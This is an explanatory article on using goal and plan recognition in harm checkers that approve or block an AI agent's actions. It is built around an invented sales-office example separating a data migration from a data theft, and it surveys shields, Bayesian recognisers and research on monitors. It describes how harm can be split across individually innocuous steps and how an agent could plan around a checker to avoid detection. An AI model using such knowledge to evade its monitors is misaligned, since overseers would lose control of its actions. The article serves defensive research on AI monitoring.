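# Goal and plan recognition in harm checks on sequences of actions

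## Harm checks, goals and plans

A harm checker is a system that decides whether a proposed action may go ahead, based on the harm it could lead to. A company might place one between an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by running commands, sending messages or moving files) and the systems the agent works on. For each action the agent proposes, the checker allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person.

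The phrase "could lead to" in that definition is hard to apply, because what an action leads to often depends on the actions around it, and a checker sees only those that have already happened. Plan recognition, a branch of artificial-intelligence research, addresses this problem with systems that infer from some of an agent's actions what the agent is trying to do and what it will probably do next. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, listed story understanding, conversation and helpful software interfaces among the field's early subjects. A harm checker could use plan recognition methods. Whether it needs them, and how far it could rely on them, depends on how the harm comes about and how early an agent's actions reveal its purpose.

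### Checking one action or a sequence

The verdict of a per-action check depends only on the current action, not on the actions before it. If an agent has taken the actions a₁, …, aₜ₋₁ and now proposes aₜ, the verdict is some function f(aₜ), so the same action always receives the same verdict. The check can still inspect every detail of the action, including which file the agent wants to move, how large the file is and where it would go.

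A composition-aware check takes into account what an action adds to earlier actions and likely later ones. Its verdict depends on the whole run so far, a₁, …, aₜ, and on some expectation about what follows. A plan's actions from the first through the present one, with none left out, form a prefix. When a checker must decide, it can have observed at most this prefix of the agent's actions.

The distinction matters because a plan's harm can lie in how its steps combine. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, a state-sponsored group that the company named GTG-1002 ran its operation through tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation".

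### An invented office example

Suppose that an AI agent works in a company's sales office and that a harm checker must approve each of its actions. The case is invented, and deliberately small. Five actions matter:

| Action | What must already hold | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| E: export the customer table | The agent has access to the customer database | An export file exists, and so does a record of the export |
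| S: open a shared folder outside the company | The agent may create outside folders | An outside folder exists |
| C: copy the export to that folder | The export file and the folder both exist | The customer data are outside the company |
| N: notify the account owner (the employee responsible for those customers) | The agent can send messages | The account owner knows of the transfer |
| D: delete the export record | The record exists | The record is gone |

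The agent could be following any of three plans. In an audit, it exports the table and compares it with another internal list, so the data never leave the company. In a supplier migration, the company is moving its customer records to a new software supplier, and the agent does E, S and C, and then usually N. In a data theft, somebody has set the agent to work for an outsider, and it does E, S and C, and then usually D.

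The word "usually" matters because an agent doing an honest migration may skip the notice or delete a record that nobody seems to need, and a thief may leave the record alone. Even the full sequence is therefore evidence about the plan, not proof. The checker can detect that the folder is outside the company but not who will open it.

The harm occurs at C, because once an outsider can read the customer table, nothing the company does to the folder will reliably undo that. Deleting the export record afterwards only makes the loss harder to notice. To prevent the theft, a checker has to decide by the time the agent proposes C, but the step that best distinguishes a thief from an honest migrator comes one action later.

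### Goals and plans

A goal is the state of affairs an agent is trying to bring about. A plan is the sequence of actions it uses to pursue that goal. In the migration, the goal is for the new supplier to hold the customer records. E, S, C and N form one plan for achieving this, and an upload through the supplier's own website would be another.

Goal recognition means using some of an agent's actions to infer which of a set of candidate goals it is pursuing. Plan recognition means inferring both the goal and the plan, including the steps still to come. A recogniser is a system that does either.

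Researchers have used the terms "plan recognition" and "goal recognition" loosely. Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, define plan recognition as inferring an agent's goals. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) shaped the modern version of the problem, but it is about recognising goals, as Masters and Vered point out in *What's the Context?*. Masters and Vered want the two terms kept apart because identifying a plan also identifies the goal, but the reverse is not always true.

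A harm checker needs to recognise the agent's plan as well as its goal. Suppose that a recogniser has seen only E and correctly infers that the agent means to hand the table to an outsider. That goal is a reason for alarm, but the checker cannot tell from it which of the coming actions does the damage. It can tell from the plan, which places the harm at C, with S still to come before it. Kautz gave predicting an agent's actions as a primary motive for plan recognition, and prediction is what a harm checker needs most.

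Plan recognition is also harder than goal recognition. An agent can often reach a given state by many routes, and the number of possible plans is unlimited if pointless detours count, while a list of goals can stay short. This is one reason so much of the evidence on how well recognition works concerns goals.

### The standard problem

Meneguzzi and Pereira (2021), in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, start from the ordinary planning problem, which has three parts: a model of how the world works, an initial state and one goal. A solution is a plan that leads from the initial state to the goal. Goal recognition keeps the first two parts, replaces the one goal with a set of candidates, and adds what the observer has seen. The result is a tuple of four elements,

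⟨Ξ, s₀, G, Ω⟩,

where Ξ is the domain model, s₀ the initial state, G the set of candidate goals and Ω the sequence of observations.

The domain model Ξ specifies what each action requires and what it changes. In the most common kind of model, a state is a set of facts. An action is possible when the state contains the facts it requires, and carrying it out adds some facts and removes others. The office table above is a small model of this kind. C requires an export file and an outside folder, and adds the fact that the data are outside. D removes the fact that an export record exists. Many models also give each action a cost, so that a recogniser can compare a direct route to a goal with a roundabout one.

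The initial state s₀ describes the office before the agent begins, with the table in its database, no export and no outside folder. The set G contains three goals: a finished audit, customer records held by the supplier, and customer records held by an outsider. Ω grows as the agent works, and after two actions of either a migration or a theft it is ⟨E, S⟩.

Observations in Ω may be missing, when the agent did something that the observer did not see, or noisy, when the observer's record contains something that did not happen. A prefix has neither flaw. A harm checker that every action must pass through comes close to having a true prefix of those actions, but it misses anything done elsewhere, such as by an accomplice on another machine. Meneguzzi and Pereira distinguish offline recognition, where the observer receives all observations before it starts, from online recognition, where they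 arrive one by one and the observer must answer again after each. A harm checker works online, whereas much of the research is on offline recognition.

The four-part definition does not specify what form the answer takes. The simplest recogniser is a filter, which returns every goal that fits the observations. Meneguzzi and Pereira note that a filter may return no goals when the observations are very noisy, and all of them when there are very few observations. In the office, a filter that has seen only E returns all three goals, which is correct but of little use. Other recognisers rank the goals from most to least likely, or give each one a probability. The posterior of a goal or plan is its probability given the observed actions, written P(g | Ω) for a goal g. Posteriors are the most informative of these answers, and the extra information matters because a checker may want to treat a 2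 per cent probability of theft differently from a 40 per cent one, even if theft ranks second both times. Most recognisers that produce posteriors use Bayes' rule, which combines how likely each goal was beforehand with how well it accounts for the actions.

### What the list of candidates takes for granted

A recogniser chooses among the candidates somebody has given it. Kautz illustrates the consequences with a world of four activities (hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque), which between them use three steps: going to the woods, getting a gun and going to a bank. The list of plans establishes that hunters and robbers get guns, but someone might get a gun for a reason that isn't on the list. To conclude that a person who gets a gun is about to hunt or rob a bank, Kautz has to add the assumption that every step belongs to some plan on the list.

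If the same person then goes to a bank, they might be going hunting and cashing a cheque on the way, though robbery is the more obvious explanation. Ruling out the hunting trip requires a further assumption, that all the observed steps belong to one plan unless there is reason to believe otherwise. This assumption would regularly be wrong for an office agent that handles several requests at once. The agent might export the customer table for an audit and open an outside folder for somebody's conference slides, and a recogniser that assumed a single plan would interpret the two actions as the start of a migration or a theft.

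The assumption of a complete list is especially doubtful for harmful plans, since nobody can write down every way of doing damage. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka describe two approaches in *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*. Suspicious plan recognition matches observations against a list of known harmful plans. Anomalous plan recognition uses a list of only normal behaviour and raises an alarm when the observations fit nothing on it. They find the second more natural for cases such as attacks on airport terminals, where there are very few recorded examples.

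Neither approach removes the difficulty in the office example. If the list of normal plans includes the migration, E, S and C all fit it, so a recogniser that looks for anomalies flags nothing when the data leave. This approach can catch unfamiliar harm, but catching a theft made of familiar steps requires something else. The obvious candidate is an estimate of how probable the theft is compared with the migration.

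### Keyhole, intended and adversarial recognition

How much an action reveals also depends on the agent's attitude to being watched. The vocabulary for this came from work on systems that deal with human users. *Beyond question answering* (Cohen, Perrault and Allen, 1982) observes that people expect a question-answering system to respond to goals and plans they have not stated. It proposes a design that recognises the user's plan and then plans a helpful reply. Kautz credits the terms "intended" and "keyhole" to a 1981 work by the same three researchers.

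In intended recognition, the agent arranges its actions to make its purpose clear, and the recogniser can rely on that. For example, an office agent might file the migration request and name the supplier before it touches the customer table. In keyhole recognition, the agent does not know or does not care that anyone is watching, so its actions are honest evidence but are not arranged to help the recogniser.

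In adversarial recognition, the agent hinders the observer. Geib and Goldman studied this setting in 2001, using computer intrusion as their example. They dropped the earlier assumption that the observer sees everything the agent does, because a hostile agent will hide what it can. Their recogniser infers unseen actions from what the observed actions require. Suppose that the office log shows E and C but no S. Copying a file to an outside folder requires an outside folder, so S must have happened unseen. The recogniser also infers unseen actions from their effects. If the export record has vanished, somebody deleted it, even if the log doesn't contain D. The recogniser adds these actions to the observed sequence until it makes sense, then weighs the goals that would explain each completed version.

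Geib and Goldman's program still assumed a known upper limit on the number of hidden actions, and that the reports it received were true and in the right order. They thought later versions could relax both assumptions.

"Adversarial" has two meanings in this literature. For Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, an adversary is an agent whose goals oppose the observer's, even if it is unaware of the observer or indifferent to it, so their title can use both "keyhole" and "adversarial". Lisý, Píbil and colleagues, in *Game-theoretic Approach to Adversarial Plan Recognition*, reserve the word for an agent that actively tries to avoid detection. They model agent and observer as opponents in a game of imperfect information, where a player may have to move without knowing everything that has happened so far. A data thief who has never heard of the harm checker is an adversary only in the first sense,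 while one who knows about the checker and plans around it is an adversary in both. The second case is much harder because the thief chooses the actions that reach the checker partly for the checker to see.

Most recognisers assume the keyhole setting. Masters and Vered found that it is the default when a paper doesn't specify a setting, and they report that work on deception regards an observer who always assumes it as naive. Meneguzzi and Pereira's survey sorts the field into sixteen entries by technique and assumption, and all are keyhole except Masters and Sardina's 2019 work on agents that behave irrationally. Meneguzzi and Pereira warn that many leading algorithms are open to misdirection as a result.

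## Whether a harm checker needs to infer the plan

A harm checker can sometimes get all the information it needs about a harm without identifying the plan. The argument for plan recognition is that the checker has to stop actions that lead to harm, and the harm an action leads to depends on the plan it belongs to. Both premises hold in the office example, but they don't show that the checker has to work out the plan.

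### Comparing the harm of allowing and blocking

Write h for the history of actions so far, a for the proposed action, π for a plan the agent might be following and P(π | h, a) for that plan's posterior. The expected harm of allowing the action is a sum over plans,

L_allow(h, a) = Σ_π P(π | h, a) · H_allow(π),

where H_allow(π) is the harm that follows if the agent is on plan π and the checker lets a through. The expected harm of blocking, L_block(h, a), uses the same posteriors, with H_block(π) in place of H_allow(π). Blocking does harm too. An honest migration that stops halfway costs the company time, and a thief who meets a block may try another route. The checker should block when L_block is the smaller of the two.

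As an invented example, suppose that 2 of every 100 runs that reach C, the copy to the outside folder, are thefts and the rest are migrations. (The audit never reaches C.) A completed theft does 100 units of harm, a blocked migration does 1, and the other two outcomes do none. Allowing C has an expected harm of 0.02 × 100 = 2, and blocking it has an expected harm of 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, so the checker should block. If 1 run in 200 were a theft, the expected harm would be 0.5 for allowing and 0.995 for blocking, so the checker should allow.

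By contrast, allowing the export, E, does no harm as long as the checker can still block C, even if the agent is certainly a thief. H_allow therefore has to account for what the checker will be able to do later. A checker that counted the full harm of a theft against E would block audits without preventing any additional harm.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, derives a comparison of this kind for a gate, a program that allows or blocks each action before it takes effect. The gate blocks when

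λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ,

where p is the probability that the action breaks the policy, λ is the weight on a violation, w is the cost of blocking a harmless action, and Γ is the expected future cost after blocking minus the expected future cost after allowing. The later steps of a plan enter through Γ. It is hard to estimate, because runs in which nothing was blocked contain no evidence of how the agent responds to a block. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically when no gate interferes. After a block, one of them stops safely and the other proposes a fresh violation. This also happened in practice: in an experiment on 389 paired tasks, a gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate in place.

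### What a score for one action cannot do

A per-action check gives each action a score f(a) and blocks the action when the score reaches some limit. The migration and the theft both begin with E, S and C, so f(E), f(S) and f(C) are the same in both. If any of these scores reaches the limit, the check stops both runs at that action. If none does, both runs get through C, and the theft is complete before N or D gives the check anything different to score. No choice of f changes this, however much data went into it, because f receives the same input both times. Adding chance doesn't help either, because a check that lets C through 30 per cent of the time lets through 30 per cent of both thefts and migrations.

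Such a score can still usefully rank C as more dangerous than E, and a rule that blocks every C allows the audits that a rule against every E would stop. But the score cannot rank two runs that propose the same action.

La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, prove a general version for conversations with a language model. They call a prompt ambiguous if answering it is useful in one conversation and completes something harmful in another. A defender that sees only the current prompt cannot rule out failure without being useless in the harmless conversation. To rule out failure, it must have zero probability of answering in the harmful conversation, and because it sees the same prompt in both, it must also have zero probability of answering in the harmless one.

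A harm checker does not need to infer the plan when the harm lies in a single action, because checking each action separately is enough. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a monitor that has a fixed list of harmful actions, observes every action and can stop any of them. If it stops a program exactly when the next action is on the list, it prevents every violation and never interrupts a permitted run. If a company forbids all copying of customer data to outside folders, its checker can likewise block every C without inferring the reason. The sales office sometimes has a good reason for C, so its checker cannot rely on such a list.

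### History, forecast and named plan

The failure of per-action scores shows that a checker may need the history of actions, but it doesn't show that the checker must infer a plan from that history. Ray gives the example of an assistant that may not transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day. If the limit is 1,000 and the assistant proposes three transfers of 400 to the same recipient in one day, the third breaks the limit although it looks exactly like the first. To catch it, the gate needs a running total for each recipient and day, but it doesn't need to infer whether the assistant is emptying the account or paying the rent in instalments.

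Sometimes the checker doesn't even need a running total, because the current state of the world already contains the relevant information. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Creating the link looks routine, but a checker with a record of the move could flag it. A checker with no memory could also flag it if it looked up what the link would expose.

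If the state doesn't hold the record, the checker has to remember it, possibly from a long way back. La Malfa and colleagues prove that no fixed window of recent prompts is enough in general, since the prompt that matters can always come just before the window. They propose a summary, called a watchman, that the system updates at every turn. The summary must distinguish two histories whenever answering now would be safe after one and unsafe after the other. With m relevant fragments, it may need 2^m states, one for each combination of fragments that could already have come up. Storing the current state takes only m bits, one per fragment, so 20 fragments need just 20 yes-or-no entries to cover 1,048,576 states.

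Working out whether a new prompt completes a harmful combination can be harder than remembering the old ones. A checker that can only test one combination at a time needs 2^N tests for N stored items in the worst case. But if adding items never makes a harmful combination harmless, a single test of everything stored is enough.

A checker that has to stop a harm before it is complete also needs some estimate of what comes next. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) makes this point about stolen data, which nobody can get back once it is out. At C, the estimate only has to cover what one copy command will do. It has to extend further ahead when harm becomes unavoidable well before it happens.

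Neither need requires the checker to name a plan. The sum for L_allow includes the plans, but its result is one number that depends on h and a. Any function r(h, a) that returns the same number, together with a matching function for blocking, supports the same decision. A statistical model can learn such a function from past runs and their outcomes, so nobody has to list the plans. Lin and colleagues train a model to predict future harm from a fixed-size summary of the history, and *ProbGuard* (2025) models the agent as a random process that moves between states, without explicitly representing its purpose.

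A checker that doesn't name the plan loses some information. A 1 per cent chance of losing 200 units and a 20 per cent chance of losing 10 both give an expected loss of 2, but a person investigating the case would want to know which it was. With a list of plans, the company can also change the loss it assigns to an outcome without retraining a model, and the checker can identify the later step at which a block would do the most good. These may be good reasons to prefer an explicit plan, but they don't make one necessary.

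### When the histories are identical

The office example is harder than it has seemed so far. The migration and the theft share every step up to C, not only the current action, so remembering the history doesn't help to distinguish them. Any recogniser or trained predictor that uses only the actions is a function of h and a, so it returns the same answer for both runs. If migrators and thieves take these three steps equally often, the odds of theft against migration are the same at C as they were before E.

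The watchman of La Malfa and colleagues cannot solve this case either, because their guarantee assumes, among other things, that answering is safe whenever a harmless conversation needs an answer. In the office example, the migration needs the copy at C, but that same copy may complete a theft.

Only prior odds or information from outside the action sequence can help answer the question. Such information includes who asked for the work, whether the new supplier exists and whose folder it is. Ray tested how much this context helps, using AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for language-model agents. He took the final action from each of 123 task plans and made two versions with identical action and instruction text. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from the output of an untrusted tool. Because the text was identical, a judge that saw only the action could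 pick out the unauthorised version only half the time. Given the context, a language model with 3 billion parameters did so in 56.1 per cent of pairs and one with 7 billion in 96.7 per cent, with ties counting as half. A model with half a billion parameters stayed at 50 per cent. The context was enough to identify the unauthorised version, but the weaker models made little use of it. Ray also stated the source of every instruction plainly, and in real logs the source may be less clear.

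*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that the harm of an agent's action lies in the relation between the authority the action exercises and the authority the user granted, and that the text a model reads doesn't contain this relation. It concludes that checks belong where actions can be compared with a known authority, because training the model to refuse can't supply that information. Ray's result supports the milder view that a capable model can use a record of who authorised what, provided that someone trustworthy keeps the record and shows it to the model.

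### Shields: blocking without an estimate of intent

A safety shield blocks any action after which harm could no longer be prevented, regardless of who is acting and why, so it does not try to tell the migrator from the thief. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines one kind of shield as a function that takes the run so far and the latest observation and returns a set of allowed actions. A shield can therefore be composition-aware without a recogniser.

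Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built theirs for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The engineers supply a safety rule and a rough model of how the environment can respond. The method turns these into a game. On each turn the environment determines what the system observes, the system picks an action, and the system loses if the play ever reaches an unsafe state. An algorithm then computes the winning region W, which contains every state from which the system can stay safe for good, whatever the environment does. In state g, after observation l, the shield allows the actions

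{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W},

where δ gives the next state of the game.

The shield therefore acts before anything looks wrong. In the paper's main example, it controls the inlet valve of a water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. Once the valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds. Up to 2 litres a second may flow in, and there may be no outflow, so opening the valve can add 6 litres. The shield forbids opening it above 93 litres, because at 94 the level could reach 100 and nothing could stop it.

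The shield forecasts what the environment might do, not what the agent will do. It doesn't need to consider what the agent wants because it can refuse a dangerous action when the agent proposes it. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as its guarantee permits. It forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed, that action would carry a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

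For a harm checker, a shield has two large advantages over plan recognition. First, it needs a list of harmful states, which can be far shorter than a list of harmful plans, and no list of plans can cover every harmful one. For example, the state "an outsider can read the customer table" covers thefts by routes that nobody has thought of. Second, an agent gains nothing by disguising its purpose, because the shield never estimates a purpose.

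Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, adapt the idea to language-model agents and replace the yes-or-no guarantee with a bound on the probability of harm. The core of the calculation is

V_k(s) = max_{a ∈ D(s)} Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′),

where V_k(s) is the worst-case probability of harm within k more actions from state s, D(s) is the set of actions the shield allows there, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′. V equals 1 in an unsafe state and 0 once the agent has halted safely. A recogniser would weight the agent's next actions by how likely they are. The maximum does away with those weights by assuming that the agent always takes the worst action the shield allows. Baheri and Wei estimate the transition probabilities from logs and add a margin for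 error. The bound then holds, at a chosen level of confidence, for any agent behind the shield, so a company can replace its language model without repeating the calculation, as long as the environment, the permissions and the definition of harm stay the same.

All of this depends on how the state is described. In a simulated file system, Baheri and Wei describe the state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has write access, whether it has obtained confirmation and whether it has already issued a destructive command. Some of these facts summarize what happened earlier. When they left out the confirmation, they detected that what happened next depended on earlier states in 4 of the 7 cases they could test. With all the facts included, they found no such dependence in 15 cases. They caution that the test can show that a set of facts is inadequate but can never prove that it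 is adequate.

### What a shield costs

In the office, a shield lets E and S through because it can still prevent the theft after either. It blocks C, since the folder may belong to an outsider. Audits run undisturbed, but every theft and every migration fails. At the earlier rate of 2 thefts in 100, the shield stops 49 honest migrations for each theft. The proof of minimum interference doesn't help the sales office, because in that proof an action counts as dangerous if harm could follow, however rarely it does.

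The shield blocks more harmless plans when the checker controls fewer steps. Suppose the checker covers the database but not the file system. E is then the last step it can stop, and the data may leave afterwards by a route it doesn't control. The shield therefore has to block E, which also stops the audits. In general, the earlier the last step the checker controls, the more harmless plans include that step.

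How much the shield restricts an agent varies with the setting. Baheri and Wei tested theirs on a 49-cell grid where moves sometimes slip, with a block of unsafe cells in the middle. It forbade 50.5 per cent of the available combinations of state and action. About half of that came from caution over limited data, since the figure would have been 25.5 per cent if the method could have used every sample. In the file system, it forbade only about four of 96 combinations (4.2 per cent), and a scripted agent still completed 99 per cent of its tasks. A language model with 7 billion parameters ended in an unsafe state in 20.7 per cent of its episodes without the shield and in none with it, and it finished the task in 55.3 per cent either way.

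However, the share of forbidden combinations is a poor guide to how much a shield hinders legitimate work. That depends on whether the work requires a forbidden step. Even on the grid, a competent agent reached its goal by going round the unsafe block. In the file system, the task was to change a production file after obtaining confirmation, which required no forbidden step. The state recorded whether confirmation had been obtained, so the shield could distinguish authorised changes from damage without a recogniser.

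The sales office could do the same by keeping a register of approved suppliers and their folders. The state after a copy to an approved folder would then differ from the state after a copy to an unknown one, so a shield could allow the migration and stop the theft without estimating anyone's intentions. This works only as far as the register is complete and accurate. The checker can't distinguish a legitimate supplier that nobody has entered yet from a thief, so it must block both or allow both.

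A shield that always halts the agent meets any safety target, but Baheri and Wei call it "safe and useless". *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes the same trade-off between safety and usefulness for run-time rules, and suggests rules that tighten under uncertainty or a suspected attack. An estimate of intent is the natural basis for that suspicion.

### What an estimate of intent adds

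An estimate of intent adds nothing to the decision when the harm is an action on a fixed list or a total above a limit. It adds a little when legitimate plans can avoid the forbidden states, because it might give a person time to investigate a suspicious run before it tries to enter one, though the barrier around those states would stop it anyway.

Inferring the plan matters most where honest and harmful plans need the same step, and its value there depends heavily on which mistakes the recogniser makes. Suppose 100 runs reach C, 98 of them migrations and 2 of them thefts. As above, a blocked migration counts as 1 unit of loss and an allowed theft as 100. Allowing every run gives a loss of 200, and a shield that blocks every C gives a loss of 98. If a recogniser with access to the request log and the supplier's details clears 90 of the migrations and neither of the thefts, the loss falls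 to 8. If it also clears one theft, the loss is 108, which is worse than with the shield.

Estimating intent could help a checker most when the last step it can block comes early in the plan, because many harmless plans include that step too. But this is also when the checker has the least evidence of intent. In the version of the office example where the checker covers only the database, it must infer the agent's purpose from a single export.

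## How observed actions become a probability for each goal

A recogniser that has seen an agent export a customer table, and nothing else, can still put a number on theft. It does this with Bayes' rule. For each goal g on the candidate list,

P(g | Ω) = P(Ω | g) · P(g) / Σ_{g′} P(Ω | g′) · P(g′).

P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the agent has done anything. P(Ω | g) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent pursuing g would produce the observed actions. The denominator makes the posteriors add up to 1. A company can estimate the priors by counting how many past exports in its records belonged to audits and how many to migrations. The likelihood is harder to estimate, but a recogniser can get it, or a substitute for it, by matching the actions against stored plans, by working out how much effort the actions would take an agent with each goal, or by counting how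 many of a goal's unavoidable steps the agent has completed.

### Matching actions against a plan library

A plan library is a collection of recipes. Each recipe breaks a task into smaller tasks, and those into actions, and specifies which must come before others. The tutorial *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)* (Mirsky, Keren and Geib, 2026) presents Kautz and Allen's 1986 work as an early example. In its cooking library, making a pasta dish consists of making noodles, boiling them and making a sauce, and making fettuccine is one way of making noodles.

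Kautz and Allen's method looks for the smallest set of top-level tasks in the library that covers every observed action. Someone who makes a marinara sauce may be preparing fettuccine marinara or chicken marinara. If the same person also makes fettuccine, fettuccine marinara explains both actions, so the method drops chicken marinara. In *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition*, Kautz gives the logical basis for such conclusions, which he calls "minimum covering entailment". Roughly, the recogniser may conclude whatever is true in all of the smallest explanations.

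This method does not assign probabilities to its conclusions, which is a serious drawback for a harm checker. In the office example, a migration and a theft each explain E, S and C with a single plan, but the method cannot represent that one is 49 times as common as the other.

Geib and Goldman's 2009 program PHATT (Probabilistic Hostile Agent Task Tracker) computes a probability for each goal from the observed actions. An explanation in PHATT is a set of partly finished plans that together account for everything observed. At each moment, an explanation implies a pending set, the actions the agent could take next. To weigh an explanation, the program multiplies the prior probabilities of its goals, the probability of each choice between alternative recipes, and the probability at each step of picking the observed action from the pending set. The posterior probability of a goal is the total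 weight of the explanations that include it, divided by the total weight of all explanations.

This simplified version of the office example uses invented numbers. Half of all runs are audits, 49 per cent are migrations and 1 per cent are thefts. The agent follows one plan and picks evenly from its pending set. An audit has to begin with E. A migration or a theft can begin with either E or S, because neither action depends on the other. So E has a likelihood of 1 under an audit and ½ under the other two goals, and the weights after E are 0.5 for audit, 0.245 for migration and 0.005 for theft. The posterior of theft is 0.005/0.75, or about 0.7 per cent. S then rules out an audit, and the posterior of theft rises to 0.005/0.25, or 2 per cent. C does not change it. If 80 per cent of thefts but only 5 per cent of migrations go on to delete the export record, then observing D, one action after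 the data have left, raises the posterior of theft to about 25 per cent.

PHATT also considers explanations with several plans at once, such as an audit that accounts for E and an unrelated errand that accounts for S. This takes a lot of computation because each new action may continue any open plan or start another. If each of ten actions fits in three places, there can be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 explanations. Mirsky and colleagues identify the need to build the complete set of explanations as PHATT's limitation. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's recogniser avoids much of that work by keeping the whole library in a single structure. It marks where each observation could fit and works out the agent's current step or past path only on request.

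All of these recognisers depend on a complete list of plans. *Assimilation in Plan Recognition via Truth Maintenance with Reduced Redundancy* (1990) notes that such systems fail on a new plan. If the office library's only plans for theft use shared folders, a thief who sends the table through a web upload matches none of them. Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, describes library-based recognisers as very fast and accurate but the libraries as laborious to write, since someone has to know the possible plans for every goal.

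### Comparing the costs of plans

A recogniser can do without a library if it can generate plans for itself. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, gave this job to a planner, a program that solves ordinary planning problems. Write c(g) for the cost of the cheapest plan for g, and c(g, Ω) for the cost of the cheapest plan for g that includes the observed actions in order. Their recogniser accepts a goal when

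c(g, Ω) = c(g),

that is, when an agent pursuing g could have done what the recogniser saw without wasting anything. The output is a set of goals with no probabilities attached.

The 2009 test removes the true goal from the set if the agent wastes a single step. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the agent takes seven actions to reach a goal that needs only three, so the test rejects that goal. The other candidate also needs three actions, but a plan that reaches it and includes the observed actions would take nine. The true goal is still the better explanation because it requires four extra actions, while the other requires six.

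Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, therefore turned the test into a matter of degree. For each goal they compute

Δ(g) = c(g, Ω) − c(g, ¬Ω),

where c(g, ¬Ω) is the cost of the cheapest plan for g that does not include the full observed sequence. The likelihood, up to a constant that cancels in Bayes' rule, is

P(Ω | g) = 1 / (1 + e^{βΔ(g)}).

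If the observed actions are a long detour for an agent pursuing g, Δ is large and the likelihood is close to 0. If avoiding them would have been less efficient, Δ is negative and the likelihood is above ½. The positive number β sets the strength of the assumption that agents avoid waste. Multiplying each goal's likelihood by its prior, then dividing by the sum of these products over all goals, gives the goal's posterior probability.

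This method requires two planner runs per goal. Ten candidate goals require 20 runs, and a harm checker that updates after each of 50 actions requires 1,000. In the worst case, the time for a single run grows exponentially with the size of the model. Vered and Kaminka's 2017 method, which Mirsky and colleagues include in their tutorial, reduces the number of runs by dropping unlikely goals and replanning only when a new observation seems to change the plan significantly.

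The formula of 2010 gives a posterior for goals, not for plans. Sohrabi and colleagues' 2016 method has the planner return many good plans for each goal instead of one. It gives each plan π an adjusted cost,

cost(π) + b₁M + b₂N,

where M is the number of actions in the plan that the observer missed, N is the number of observations that the plan does not explain, and b₁ and b₂ are penalties. Cheaper plans get more weight, and a goal's weight is the sum over its plans. A checker could read the dangerous step off the heaviest plans, at the price of a longer search.

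Planners can also use plan libraries. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016) shows how to translate a plan library into a planning model, so that a planner can do the matching. A company that has already written recipes for some harmful plans can therefore reuse them with a planner.

### The cost method on a grid

For example, an agent on a four-connected grid can move one cell up, down, left or right, and each move costs 1. The agent starts at (0,0). The candidate goals are A at (4,4) and B at (−4,4), each eight moves away, and they have equal priors.

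For agents that follow paths, a simpler calculation will do. Masters and Sardina, whose path-planning work Masters and Vered list among the extensions of Ramírez and Geffner's approach, need only the agent's present cell. With s for the start and n for the present cell, the cost difference becomes

δ(g) = c(n, g) − c(s, g),

the optimal cost from the present cell to the goal minus the optimal cost from the start. It is negative when the agent has got closer. Weighting each goal by e^{−δ(g)} and dividing by the sum gives these posteriors:

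| Present cell | δ(A) | δ(B) | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0,2) | −2 | −2 | 0.50 |
| (1,2) | −3 | −1 | 0.88 |
| (2,2) | −4 | 0 | 0.98 |

The two moves up bring the agent closer to both goals, so the goals tie at (0,2). The move right to (1,2) takes the agent one step closer to A and one step further from B. The weights are then e³ ≈ 20.1 for A and e¹ ≈ 2.7 for B, and A's share is 20.1/22.8 = 0.88.

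The recogniser can ignore the route the agent took because the number of moves already made is the same for every goal. At (1,2) the agent has made three moves. If it is going to A, its whole trip will take 3 + 5 = 8 moves, the minimum. If it is going to B, the trip will take 3 + 7 = 10, two more than necessary. Weights of e⁰ and e^{−2} again give A a probability of 0.88. On the same evidence, the 2010 formula with β = 1 gives a somewhat lower figure. An agent going to A could have avoided these three moves without a longer trip, so Δ(A) = 0 and the likelihood is 0.5. For B, Δ is 2 and the likelihood is 0.12, which makes A's posterior 0.81. The two figures differ because they come from different guesses about how often agents waste moves, and neither is the correct one.

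This setting requires little computation. One search outward from each goal finds the distance to that goal from every cell, and each later update takes one subtraction per goal.

The same weights apply to the office. Suppose an audit takes two actions, E and then a comparison with the internal list. An auditor who did E, S and C on the way would have wasted two actions, and a migrator or a thief none. With equal priors, the posterior of theft is 1/(1 + 1 + e^{−2}), or 47 per cent. With the priors used for PHATT above, it is 1.8 per cent. The wasted actions make the audit unlikely, but again only the priors separate migration from theft. Researchers often assume equal priors for simplicity, and a harm checker that did the same would judge nearly every migration about as likely to be theft as not.

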